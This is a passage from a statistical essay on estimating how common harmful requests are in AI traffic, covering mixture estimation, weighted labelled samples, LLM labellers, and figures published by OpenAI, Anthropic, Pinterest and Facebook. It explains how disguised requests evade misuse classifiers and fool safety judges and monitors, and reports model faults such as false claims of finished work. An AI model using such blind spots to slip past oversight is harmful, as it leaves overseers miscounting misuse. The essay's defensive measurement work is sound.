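In the original running example, the smallest ratio is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, so the bound is 0.19% for a true prevalence of 0.20%. After the adaptation, the ratio is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, and the bound is 0.23% for a true prevalence of 0.40%. An attacker who makes harmful requests look ordinary breaks the condition, because the new harmful density contains part of the benign one. The bound remains valid but counts the disguised requests as benign.

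Irreducibility can hold even when both classes can receive every score. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different centres, where the known class is spread at least as widely as the unknown one. The unknown class's density divided by the known class's then approaches zero at one end of the scale. For misuse scores, the company would have to look for this pattern among the very lowest scores, using narrow bins. If even a few harmful requests were disguised well enough to score that low, they could spoil the result.

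Irreducibility alone also does not guarantee that an estimate improves quickly with more data. According to *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (2016), the original estimator can converge arbitrarily slowly under this condition. In *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, Scott (2015) proved a rate under a stricter assumption, which in this setting requires a range of scores that only benign requests receive. The error then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the smaller sample's size, so the amount of benign reference data again limits accuracy.

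Assuming irreducibility does not give a general upper limit either. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no useful upper confidence limit can work for every pair of densities, because harmful items can be arbitrarily hard to tell from benign ones. There is an exception for data with a fixed, finite set of possible values, such as binned scores. But the company would still have to assume that some bin contained no harmful requests, and that assumption is false if harmful requests are successfully disguised as benign.

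Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, describe applications in which the condition fails without any attacker. A radiation detector, for example, may pick up background radiation at every energy that the source of interest emits. They show that knowing the class probability at a single point is enough to recover the right share. For misuse, the formula is

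1 − θ = (share of requests in the bin that are benign) × f/b.

In the adaptation example, 99.83% of the requests in the lowest bin are benign. Multiplying this by 0.9478/0.95 gives 0.996, so θ is 0.4%. Even if the company knew only that at least 0.1% of the requests in that bin were harmful, the lower bound on θ would rise from 0.23% to 0.33%. But the company would need labels to learn either figure, and harmful requests are even rarer in the lowest bin than in traffic as a whole.

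The reference data may themselves be mixtures. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, study detectors that distinguish neutrons from gamma rays, where nobody can collect a pure sample of either. They can recover both original densities if neither is itself a mixture that includes the other and the two contamination rates add up to less than 1. When the first condition fails, their method finds the most clearly separated pair of densities that fits the data. A company using this method, if its harmful examples included well-disguised requests, would treat those requests as mislabeled benign examples.

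### Reporting a range of prevalences

Unlike a lower bound, a sensitivity range uses what the company knows about harmful requests, but it doesn't assume that the old true positive rate is still right. To produce one, the company calculates the adjusted count for every true positive rate it considers plausible and publishes all the results. The table shows such a range for the adaptation example at a threshold of 0.9. Its three false positive rates cover roughly the 95% interval that 100,000 benign reference requests would give.

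| Current true positive rate | False positive rate 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.60% | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| 5% | 1.21% | 0.81% | 0.40% |

If the company believed the true positive rate was between 10% and 60%, it would report a prevalence of 0.03–0.60%. This range is much wider than the 0.05–0.08% it would get by treating the old densities as exact, but it contains the true value.

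The prevalence range is only as reliable as the limits set on the true positive rate. The old rate can serve as the upper limit if the company has no reason to think that disguises are raising scores. For the lower limit, the company could have red-teamers test the classifier with disguises now in circulation, or look at how far the rate fell in earlier episodes. It should set both limits before calculating the prevalence, because otherwise it could pick limits that support the conclusion it prefers.

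Often the company only needs to know how wrong its assumption would have to be to reverse a conclusion. Suppose it wants to announce that misuse has fallen from 0.20%. If the false positive rate is 0.10%, misuse has fallen only if the current true positive rate is above about 20%. Readers can judge that condition more easily than a claim that the harmful density has not changed.

Combining thresholds can narrow the range. Suppose the company is confident that between 40% and 100% of harmful requests still score above 0.25. The adjusted count at that threshold then gives a prevalence of 0.23–0.63%. If 5–60% of harmful requests score above 0.9, the adjusted count at 0.9 gives 0.07–0.81%, so only prevalences from 0.23% to 0.63% are consistent with both thresholds. But if the company measured the false positive rate at the lower threshold as 5.1% instead of 5.0%, the range at that threshold would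 become 0.13–0.34%, which excludes the true prevalence of 0.40%.

The company could also assign probabilities to the possible true positive rates and report a Bayesian interval, as in the reanalysis of the Santa Clara survey. The interval would depend heavily on those probabilities, because a small number of flagged requests could result from either a low true positive rate or a low prevalence.

### What robust estimators protect against

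An estimator is robust if small departures from its assumptions cannot cause large errors. The earlier result by Lecestre about extra classes is a guarantee of this kind. If a fraction λ of the data comes from an unknown extra source, then with high probability the squared error of maximum likelihood is at most a constant times λ plus a term for random variation.

This guarantee is very weak for rare classes because it limits the square of the error. If 0.2% of traffic came from the extra source, the prevalence estimate could be wrong by about 2 percentage points and still satisfy the guarantee, even with the constant set to 1. That error is roughly ten times the prevalence in the running example.

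It also does not cover adversarial contamination, a stronger case that Lecestre leaves to future work. In Lecestre's model, the extra data can have any distribution but are drawn at random like the rest.

A better guarantee would not solve the company's problem, because the estimator is designed to estimate the class shares with the contamination excluded. Suppose a million requests include 2,000 harmful ones that still score as they used to and another 2,000 whose disguise gives them a new distribution of scores. If the estimator perfectly excludes the disguised requests as contamination, its estimate of the harmful share is 2,000 out of the remaining 998,000, or about 0.2%, when the true share is 0.4%.

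Other recent methods also assume a fixed density. *Positive unlabeled data and prior shift estimation* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2026) estimates the share of positives in new data from older data that contain known positives and unlabelled items, but no known negatives. This could help a company that had a file of confirmed misuse but no reliable benign sample. However, the method is designed for changes in the class shares, so it would still require current harmful requests to resemble those in the file.

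## Replacing the assumption with labelled samples of traffic

A company can estimate the share of harmful requests in its current traffic by labelling a random sample and counting the harmful ones, without knowing how harmful requests scored in the past. However, it may have to label many requests to find a few harmful ones. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a uniform sample of 6,000 requests contains only about 12. The company can reduce the labelling needed by using the misuse classifier's scores to choose which requests to label. This does not require the score density of either harmful or benign requests to stay fixed.

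### Sampling with known probabilities

The company gives each request a known probability π of selection, which rises with the score but is never zero. It labels the requests it selects and counts each harmful one as 1/π requests:

estimate = (1/N) Σ y/π,

where N is the number of requests in the traffic, y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a benign one, and the sum runs over the sample. This is inverse-probability weighting, which survey statisticians have used since the 1940s.

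If a harmful request has a selection probability of 1 in 100, it adds 100 to the sum one time in 100 and nothing the rest of the time. On average it adds 1, and so does every other harmful request, whatever its score. The estimate is right on average even if the scores are useless, and is wrong on average only if some harmful requests have no chance of selection. A company that never labelled requests scoring below 0.25 would miss all the harmful requests below that score.

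The table shows this applied to the adaptation example, in which 4,000 of a million requests are harmful and many of those 4,000 score low. The company labels 6,000 requests.

| Score | All requests | Labelled | Each counts as | Harmful in sample, on average | Estimated harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 947,800 | 3,000 | 316 | 5.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.25–0.5 | 41,040 | 1,000 | 41 | 29.2 | 1,200 |
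| 0.5–0.9 | 9,764 | 1,000 | 9.8 | 81.9 | 800 |
| 0.9–1 | 1,396 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 286.5 | 400 |

The average estimate is 4,000 harmful requests, or 0.40%, whereas the adjusted count gave 0.066%. Adaptation makes the estimate less precise. Before adaptation, when the prevalence was 0.2%, the same plan had a standard error of 0.021 percentage points, and a uniform sample would have needed about 45,000 labels to match it. After adaptation, the standard error is 0.075 points, only slightly below the 0.081 points of a uniform sample of 6,000.

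### When harmful requests score low

About 90% of the remaining variance comes from the lowest bin, where each harmful request in the sample represents 316 harmful requests in the bin. Suppose one in a thousand requests in this bin is harmful, or 948 in all. A uniform sample of 3,000 from the bin then contains three harmful requests on average, but the number varies a great deal from sample to sample.

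| Harmful requests found | Chance of this result | Estimate for the bin (true value 948) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 0–1,170 |
| 1 | 15% | 316 | 8–1,760 |
| 3 | 22% | 948 | 195–2,770 |
| 6 | 5% | 1,896 | 700–4,130 |

Even if the company finds exactly three harmful requests, the interval runs from 0.02% to 0.28% of all traffic, so the interval for this bin alone is wider than the original prevalence of 0.2%. These intervals use exact probabilities because the usual interval of two standard errors either side is unreliable for such small counts. To bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true number, the company would have to label 100,000 requests to find about 100 harmful ones. At a minute each, that would take about 1,700 hours.

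Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, encountered this problem in a set of 142,404 card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. They tested three methods that use a model's scores to choose which transactions to label. With about 3,560 labels, the methods' 95% intervals contained the true share of fraud only 63–82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform sampling. Coverage was this low even though all three methods spread half of the selection probability evenly over the transactions.

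The likely reason is that the model gave 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%. A sample that misses all of these gives too low an estimate and too narrow an interval, because it contains no evidence of how much a single one would have changed the result. The estimator Wu and colleagues propose is still unbiased, but only because a few overestimates offset many underestimates. A company with few harmful requests in its sample should therefore distrust a narrow interval.

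According to Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, the best selection probabilities are proportional to the typical size of the model's error. If the company predicts each request's chance of being harmful from its bin, this rule assigns about 62% of the labels to the lowest bin before adaptation and 79% after it, because that bin is so large. In a survey of presidential approval, Li and colleagues found that sampling by a poor model's uncertainty did worse than uniform sampling. They therefore propose mixing the two designs, with more weight on uniform sampling when the error estimates are less reliable.

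### Pinterest's daily samples

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has used a system of this kind for more than a year to measure how often its users see content that breaks its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to violating posts. Each post gets a sampling weight

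w = Cᵛ(sᵞ + ε),

where C is its number of views and s is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses for enforcement. The exponents v and γ set how strongly views and scores affect selection, and the small constant ε keeps every post in reach. A post without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1.

A language model labels the sampled posts, following a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. If p is a post's share of the total weight and Y is 1 for a violation, the estimate is

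Σ(CY/p) / Σ(C/p).

With Pinterest's settings, C/p is nearly proportional to 1/s. A violating post that scored 0.01 therefore counts about 90 times as much as one that scored 0.9. For AI requests, C would be 1, because each request occurs once.

Pinterest's system labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day across three policy areas and can typically detect a change of 5–6.5% in average prevalence from one week to the next. Using the scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Pinterest keeps the prevalences confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

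The gain in precision is also smaller than the higher share of violating posts suggests. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and drew 500 samples of 10,000 items each. The table shows the results as they increased γ.

| γ | Violations in sample | Width of 95% interval (γ = 1 set to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (scores ignored) | 0.5% | about 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1 |
| 2 | not stated | about 0.85 |
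| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |

At γ = 4 the sample contained many violations, but a few low-scoring items with huge weights dominated each estimate. The advice is to use the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

In another test, making the scores worse while leaving the violations unchanged widened the intervals by 27% under moderate deterioration and 63% under severe deterioration. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, as the theory predicts. Even the severe case was mild compared with a successful disguise, because violations still scored 0.5 on average and other items only about 0.29.

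The labels have errors too, and false positives matter most when the class is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a language model with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate f of 0.1% would label 0.19% of views as violating. Pinterest publishes the uncorrected figure internally until f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or until the gap between the model's and people's labels approaches the smallest change the system should detect. It then applies the adjusted count, using the labeller's own error rates.

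For a measured prevalence of 0.2%, the rule requires a correction when f is 0.02% or more. Checking whether f is that high takes a lot of human work, because 10,000 benign requests would contain only two false positives at a rate of 0.02%.

### Reusing the labels across experiments

Pinterest also wants to know how each planned change to the site affects prevalence. It tests changes by showing different versions to different groups of users, but labelling a separate sample for every group would cost too much. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system that reuses the labels from the daily samples. It divides the scores into buckets, measures the prevalence in each bucket across the whole site, and uses these figures to compute a calibrated average for each group. This assumes the calibration curve is the same in every group. The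 system covers about 100 experiments and 250 groups of users a day, with no extra labels. In about 300 comparisons with direct labelling, its 95% interval contained the direct estimate 92% of the time.

Differences between groups are a harder test of the reused calibration. In one experiment, Pinterest filtered out posts that scored high for either of two content categories. The filters reduced prevalence by 19% and 24% according to direct labelling, and by 27% and 36% according to the reused calibration. Xu and colleagues write that all the system's estimates fell within the 95% intervals from direct labelling, but one estimate, 0.87%, is below its interval of 0.91–1.11%. Both methods showed that the filters worked, but the reused calibration made them look considerably more effective.

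In another experiment, direct labelling gave prevalence estimates of 3.83% and 3.67% for the two groups, a difference that chance could easily explain. The second system estimated the difference each day and found it consistently negative, so Xu and colleagues concluded that prevalence had fallen by about 4%. But the daily estimates all used the same bucket prevalences, so while their agreement is good evidence that the scores changed, it is evidence of a change in prevalence only if the curve was the same in both groups.

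Xu and colleagues report that the shared curve works for countries but can fail for topics. For example, the share of AI-generated images at a given score can differ between art and home decoration. The same problem would arise for misuse if one group contained more disguised requests. New labels from the whole site would correct the site's average but not the comparison between groups.

### Facebook's model for very few positive labels

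*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook handled even rarer classes. After the company removed the most obvious violations, as few as one to ten items in 100,000 still broke some policies. People labelled about 1,000 items a day for each policy, and on many days they found no violations. Facebook therefore reported an upper limit on prevalence, which the true value should exceed only 2.5% of the time.

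The simpler of their two models divides the scores into K buckets. In each bucket, it starts as if people had already labelled 1/K of a violating item and 1/K of a harmless one. If they then find v violations among n labels, the estimated prevalence in the bucket is

(v + 1/K) / (n + 2/K).

The model weights these estimates by each bucket's share of all content and computes the upper limit from their combined variance, so even a bucket without any violations adds some uncertainty. The second model uses 100 buckets and assumes that neighbouring buckets have similar prevalences, so it can estimate the prevalence in a bucket with no labels from the buckets around it.

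In simulations based on a policy with a prevalence of 0.03%, both new models' upper limits were wrong about as often as intended once there were more than 20,000 labels. The bootstrap, which Facebook had used before, usually set the limit too low, because a sample without violations always gives an estimate of zero. For a policy with a prevalence of 0.26%, no method was accurate with 30,000 labels. Both models were accurate with 50,000, while the bootstrap needed at least 100,000.

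These models cannot make up for missing evidence either. In the earlier bin, one request in a thousand is harmful. If a sample of 3,000 contained no harmful requests, the simpler model with four buckets would put the upper limit on the bin's harmful share at about 0.04%, well below the true 0.1%. This would happen in 5% of samples, so the limit would be too low twice as often as intended.

Facebook pooled 30 days of data to collect about 30,000 labels. Its experts thought this was the longest period over which large changes would remain visible. A month may be too long if attackers can change their methods within days. Torabi and colleagues also found that calibration curves often dropped at the highest scores, because Facebook had already removed most of the true violations there. Enforcement can therefore change the curve even if users' behaviour stays the same.

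### Prediction-powered inference

All these systems use the scores to choose or group the items to label. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, also put a model's predictions into the estimate itself:

estimate = average prediction over all traffic + average of (label − prediction) over the labelled sample.

The second term measures how far off the predictions are and corrects the first term, so the estimate is valid for any model as long as the labelled sample is random. Better predictions have smaller errors, which makes the intervals narrower. If some requests are more likely to be sampled than others, the company divides each error by the request's selection probability.

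In the running example, the company could use the old calibration curve as its prediction. With 6,000 uniformly sampled labels and no adaptation, this reduces the standard error from 0.058 to 0.047 points, as much as 50% more labels would. After adaptation, the old curve alone gives 0.16% instead of the true 0.40%. The second term adds back the missing 0.24 points on average, but the standard error is about 0.081 points with or without the predictions.

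Bad predictions can make the estimate worse than one based on the labels alone. If every request scored at the middle of its bin and the company used these raw scores as probabilities, the variance would roughly triple. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) avoids this by giving the predictions an adjustable weight, which shrinks towards zero when they do not help.

### Updating the harmful density from confirmed cases

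A company could instead keep the mixture method and replace h every month with the scores of newly confirmed harmful requests. This adds little work, because reviewers already confirm such cases in their ordinary work. However, most detection starts with a high score, so confirmed cases underrepresent harmful requests with low scores.

Suppose that after adaptation, reviewers read every request scoring above 0.5. They confirm 1,200 harmful requests, 400 of which score above 0.9, so the company estimates a true positive rate of 33% at the 0.9 threshold when the actual rate is 10%. The adjusted count becomes 0.12%, up from 0.066% but still far below the true share of 0.40%. A threshold of 0.5 also gives 0.12%, because every confirmed case scores above 0.5 and the measured true positive rate there is 100%. Both thresholds now give the same estimate, but it leaves out the 2,800 harmful requests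 that scored 0.5 or below, which nobody read.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has the same limitation. It compares automated judges with people on 6,642 answers that AI models gave to harmful requests, but people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. The labels show how often the judges raise false alarms on such answers, but they provide little information about harmful answers that that other judge missed.

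User reports and tips from other companies can add cases that the classifier missed, but each source has its own gaps. A sample with known selection probabilities is a better way to update h. The 6,000 labels in the first table would include about 400 harmful requests, and weighting them by 1/π gives an estimate of the current h that isn't biased toward the cases the classifier detects. The company could then use the mixture method for daily estimates until the next sample, so it would only have to assume that the density stays fixed for a few weeks. The share of h in the lowest bin would still be estimated from about five requests.

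### Disguises that deceive the labeller

The weights correct for how the company chose the sample, but they don't correct wrong labels. In the adaptation example, suppose a language model recognises 90% of the harmful requests that score above 0.25 but only 40% of those that score below it. It then labels 2,800 of the 4,000 harmful requests as harmful, and the estimate is 0.28% instead of 0.4%.

Such errors are plausible. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different writing style could make a safety judge miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges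 often did little better than chance on answers produced by attacks.

One reply is that a labeller can take more time than a live classifier and read the whole conversation, including the model's answer. A request disguised as fiction may lead to an answer that contains plain instructions. Reading the answer helps only if it is easy to judge, and Eiras and colleagues found that attacks which altered the answers made some judges classify every harmful answer as safe. Labels that trigger no enforcement, like Pinterest's, also help a little, for the same reason that a classifier used only for measurement does.

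Using several labels per item reduces some errors. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, the share of violations found by single language models ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's share to 4 points above it. A majority vote of three model labels came within 5 points of the reviewer's share, still below it, with fewer false alarms. Voting doesn't help when the same disguise fools all the labellers.

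The stronger reply is to have people check some of the labels, but the correction depends on which labels they check. If they checked only high-scoring requests in the example, they would estimate the labeller's true positive rate at 90% and correct the share of harmful requests to 0.31%. The true positive rate over all harmful requests is 70%, which gives the right share, 0.40%. Dobi and colleagues therefore draw the human checks from the same probability sample as the labels and apply the same weighting. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of language models that label online conversations, likewise found that correcting for overall error rates did not remove errors that varied with the structure of the conversation. It recommends using the model to help choose which comments people label, and basing the result on the people's labels.

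This again requires people to read many low-scoring requests. To learn that the labeller misses 60% of the harmful requests in the lowest bin, they have to find some of those requests themselves, at a rate of about five per 3,000 read. If a disguise also deceives the human reviewers, estimates based on their labels will leave out the harmful requests that use it.

### Intent that a single request does not show

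Since a single request may not show what the sender wants, the company can instead sample whole conversations, or sample users and then some of each user's conversations. If it selects a user with probability 1/50 and then samples one in ten of that user's conversations, each sampled conversation counts as 500. Dobi and colleagues suggest a similar two-stage design for estimating the share of users who saw a violation, but have not yet developed it.

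Reviewers see more evidence of intent when they label whole conversations or accounts instead of single exchanges. The fake dating profiles described earlier looked like role-play in any single exchange, but a reviewer who saw thousands of similar conversations from one account would probably have become suspicious. These larger units take longer to read, so the same budget covers fewer of them, and the result is the share of conversations or users that are harmful, rather than of requests. Some intentions never appear in the text, as with the student and the poisoner who ask the same question.

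### Who may read the traffic

People tell AI models things they would not want a stranger to read, and contracts or laws may forbid a company from reading them. Automated labelling reduces the number of people who see the text. Pinterest's labeller works on posts and their metadata without user identities, and the company restricts access to the samples and limits how long it keeps them.

In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) used 2,977 incident logs from a British police force to find out how many incidents involved vulnerable people. Before releasing the logs, the force used software to remove every word that was not on an approved list, about 7% of the text. A language model on a university's secure computers then labelled the remaining text.

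These precautions limited the analysis to a small model that the secure computers could run, and it labelled too many incidents as showing signs of vulnerability. After people had reviewed 250 passages, the estimated share of incidents with signs of mental ill health fell from 29.4% to 22.9%, with a 95% interval of 19.4–26.7%. The share with signs of substance misuse fell from 12.8% to 5.0%. So few human labels were enough for a useful estimate only because these classes are common.

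Traffic that nobody is allowed to label, even by machine, cannot be sampled, and weighting the labelled samples cannot make them represent it. Asking users for permission does not solve this, because people who send harmful requests have more reason to refuse. If a fifth of the traffic is off limits and the prevalence in the rest is 0.2%, the company can conclude from the labels alone only that the overall prevalence is between 0.16% and 20.16%. It may still be allowed to run the classifier on the off-limits traffic and keep only the counts in each score bin. It could then apply the calibration curve from the rest of the traffic, but the estimate for that fifth would again depend on an assumption it cannot check.

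## What published figures for AI systems measured

Outsiders can rarely read an AI company's traffic, so most published figures about it come from the companies. The main figures cover people in distress, faults in models' answers, banned accounts and a search for biological misuse. None gives the share of all requests that are harmful, and no AI developer is known to have made a mixture-weight estimate.

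### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of distress or dependence among ChatGPT users.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the share of users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. One person can show several kinds of sign and so be counted in more than one row, which means the share of users with at least one kind of sign could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%.

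The population is everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week. The labeller is OpenAI's own detection system, which follows written definitions that the company reviews with outside experts. OpenAI calls the results its best current estimates and warns that they "may change materially" as its definitions and methods develop. It adds that small differences in measurement can have a large effect when events are this rare.

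OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives, as in screening for a rare disease. But it gives no error rates or intervals and describes no correction for false positives. Unless it made a correction it doesn't mention, the figures are right only if false positives and missed cases happen to cancel out.

False alarms can distort a share of users more than a share of messages. Suppose the system wrongly flags one message in 100,000 for psychosis or mania, and counts a user as soon as it flags one of their messages. False alarms would make up a tenth of the 0.01% of messages flagged. But someone who sends 35 messages in a week would have about a 0.035% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. If that were typical, false alarms would make up half of the 0.07% of users flagged.

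The labels are also uncertain. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in conversations of this kind agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. They were rating the answers, not the users' state of mind, which is probably no easier to judge from text.

Adaptation is probably a smaller problem here than with misuse. Some people may learn that certain words bring up a crisis line and avoid those words, but a person in distress usually has less reason than a fraudster to disguise what they write.

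### How often the model's answers go wrong

Other figures measure what the model did. *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing*, a news summary from The Biggish, covers a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Severe reality distortion, in which the model gives false information and the user believes it, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Action distortion, in which the model writes a complete script for a decision and the user follows it word for word, occurred in about 1 in 6,000.

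These rates count conversations, and the person in a counted conversation may have asked for nothing harmful. For example, someone who wants honest advice about a quarrel can end up with a distorted picture of it. A company therefore can't use these rates to estimate misuse.

A rate of 1 in 1,300 corresponds to about 1,150 of the 1.5 million conversations. Chance would change that number by only about 6% either way, but labelling errors could matter far more. Reading every conversation would take 25,000 hours at a minute each, so at least some of the labelling must have been automatic. If the labeller wrongly flagged 0.04% of ordinary conversations, those errors would account for about half of the reported rate. The estimate is therefore reliable only if the false positive rate is far below 0.08% or has been corrected for. The conclusion that the rates are climbing also depends on the labeller's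 error rates having stayed the same while the conversations changed.

OpenAI has tested whether outsiders could estimate such rates without access to private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in it had agreed to the release of their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models. The test had three steps:

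1. Draw about 100,000 of these conversations at random, and have each of five recent OpenAI models write a new final answer.
2. Have one of the five, GPT-5 Thinking, check all the answers for 19 kinds of fault, such as hateful content or false claims about finished work.
3. Compare the rates with OpenAI's estimates for the same faults in its real traffic, based on roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

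The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. The true rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so an outsider could still tell common faults from rare ones, but would find it very hard to notice a rate doubling. If an estimate of 0.2% were off by up to a factor of 11, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.02% and 2.2%.

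The errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely tied to work with tools or long tasks. Most WildChat conversations are short, and about two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages. The method assumes that old public conversations can stand in for current private ones, and its errors were largest for the kinds of use that have changed most.

OpenAI's estimates for real traffic are rough for the rarest faults. At a rate of 0.001%, 200,000 conversations would contain about two cases, and finding two is consistent with true rates from about 0.0001% to 0.004%. If similar judges graded both sets of answers, their shared mistakes would also make both rates wrong without creating a difference between them.

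This approach could not measure how common harmful requests are, because it keeps the old requests and replaces only the answers. Counting the harmful requests in WildChat would not help much either, because those requests date from 2023 and 2024, and people planning a crime had good reason not to let their chats be published.

### Bans, referrals and flags

More recent figures published by companies count enforcement actions. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026 but doesn't give the total number of accounts, so the share banned can't be calculated. The count also includes accounts that broke other rules, such as the limits on which countries may use Claude. A person who opens a new account after every ban is counted each time, and better detection raises the count even if misuse stays the same.

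The appeals provide some evidence of how many bans were mistaken. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is 0.4% of all bans but 10.6% of the appeals. If 10.6% of all 11.4 million bans were mistaken, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

The same page shows how much a count can depend on the detector. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, 12,614 because an upload matched a known image and 2,018 because a classifier recognised new material. Matching can't find images that nobody has catalogued, so the split does not show how common new material is.

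OpenAI has published a count of its law enforcement referrals, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown. A change in its referral rules could double the count without any change in users' behaviour.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to reporting what an adjusted count needs. It tests an Anthropic detector in which Claude receives a short instruction after each answer to assess the safety of the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the detector flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. If it flagged 1.2% of all conversations, the adjusted count would be (0.012 − 0.01) / (0.78 − 0.01), or 0.26% of conversations.

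However, that would estimate the share the stronger classifier would flag, which can differ from the share that is harmful. Suppose everything the stronger classifier flags is harmful, but it flags only 60% of the harmful conversations. If self-assessment flagged none of the other 40%, its true positive rate would be 47% and the prevalence would be 0.44%. In practice, self-assessment may flag some of them, since it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Its true positive rate could therefore be higher than 47%, but a comparison with another classifier can't establish how much higher.

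### Anthropic's search of 133 million exchanges

Anthropic runs classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they were mistakenly not running on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. The largest published search for one kind of misuse came after this mistake. The following figures come from The Next Web's news article on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

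About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking, as well as the logging that would have let reviewers find flagged traffic later. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out someone with dangerous aims.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors and other platform users had sent and flag harmful biological content. The table shows where the flagged transcripts came from.

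| Source | Flagged transcripts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the third row and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations covered knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

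The model flagged 62 transcripts that Anthropic couldn't attribute to its own teams or to red-teaming, or about one for every two million exchanges. This figure leaves out harmful transcripts that the model failed to flag, so the true rate of misuse could be higher. It also describes contractors, who may differ greatly from customers.

### What finding none supports

Suppose that M harmful transcripts exist, that the reviewing model catches each one independently with probability r, and that staff then read and recognise every one it catches. The chance of finding none is

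(1 − r)ᴹ.

The 95% upper limit is the value of M at which this chance falls to 5%:

M = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r).

| Chance of catching each harmful transcript (r) | 95% upper limit on their number |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

Even the last row implies a reassuringly low prevalence, since 298 transcripts among 133 million exchanges is about two per million. Labelling a random sample could hardly match this, because reviewers would have to read about 14 million exchanges and find none harmful to show that there were fewer than about 28 harmful ones in total. But with biological weapons, a company cares more about the number of serious cases than their share of traffic, and 28 undetected attempts would be very different from one.

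The upper limit depends entirely on r, and a search that finds nothing provides no information about r. Disguise would lower r, because the model would be less likely to catch someone who split a project into innocent-looking questions, or presented it as ordinary vaccine research, than someone who asked directly. If r were 90% for blunt requests and 1% for disguised ones, a search that found nothing would nearly rule out two blunt transcripts but would still be consistent with almost 300 disguised ones.

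Human review can lower r further. If the model catches half of the harmful transcripts and reviewers recognise 40% of those, r is 20% and the limit rises from 4 to 13. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use reduced false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also removed most of the true positives.

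The formula also assumes that the model catches or misses each transcript independently. If one contractor had used the same disguise in 200 conversations, the model might well have missed all of them. In the extreme case, where it catches either all or none of a person's harmful transcripts, the formula limits the number of people with harmful transcripts, not the number of transcripts. With r at 50%, the search could not rule out four such people, each with any number of harmful conversations.

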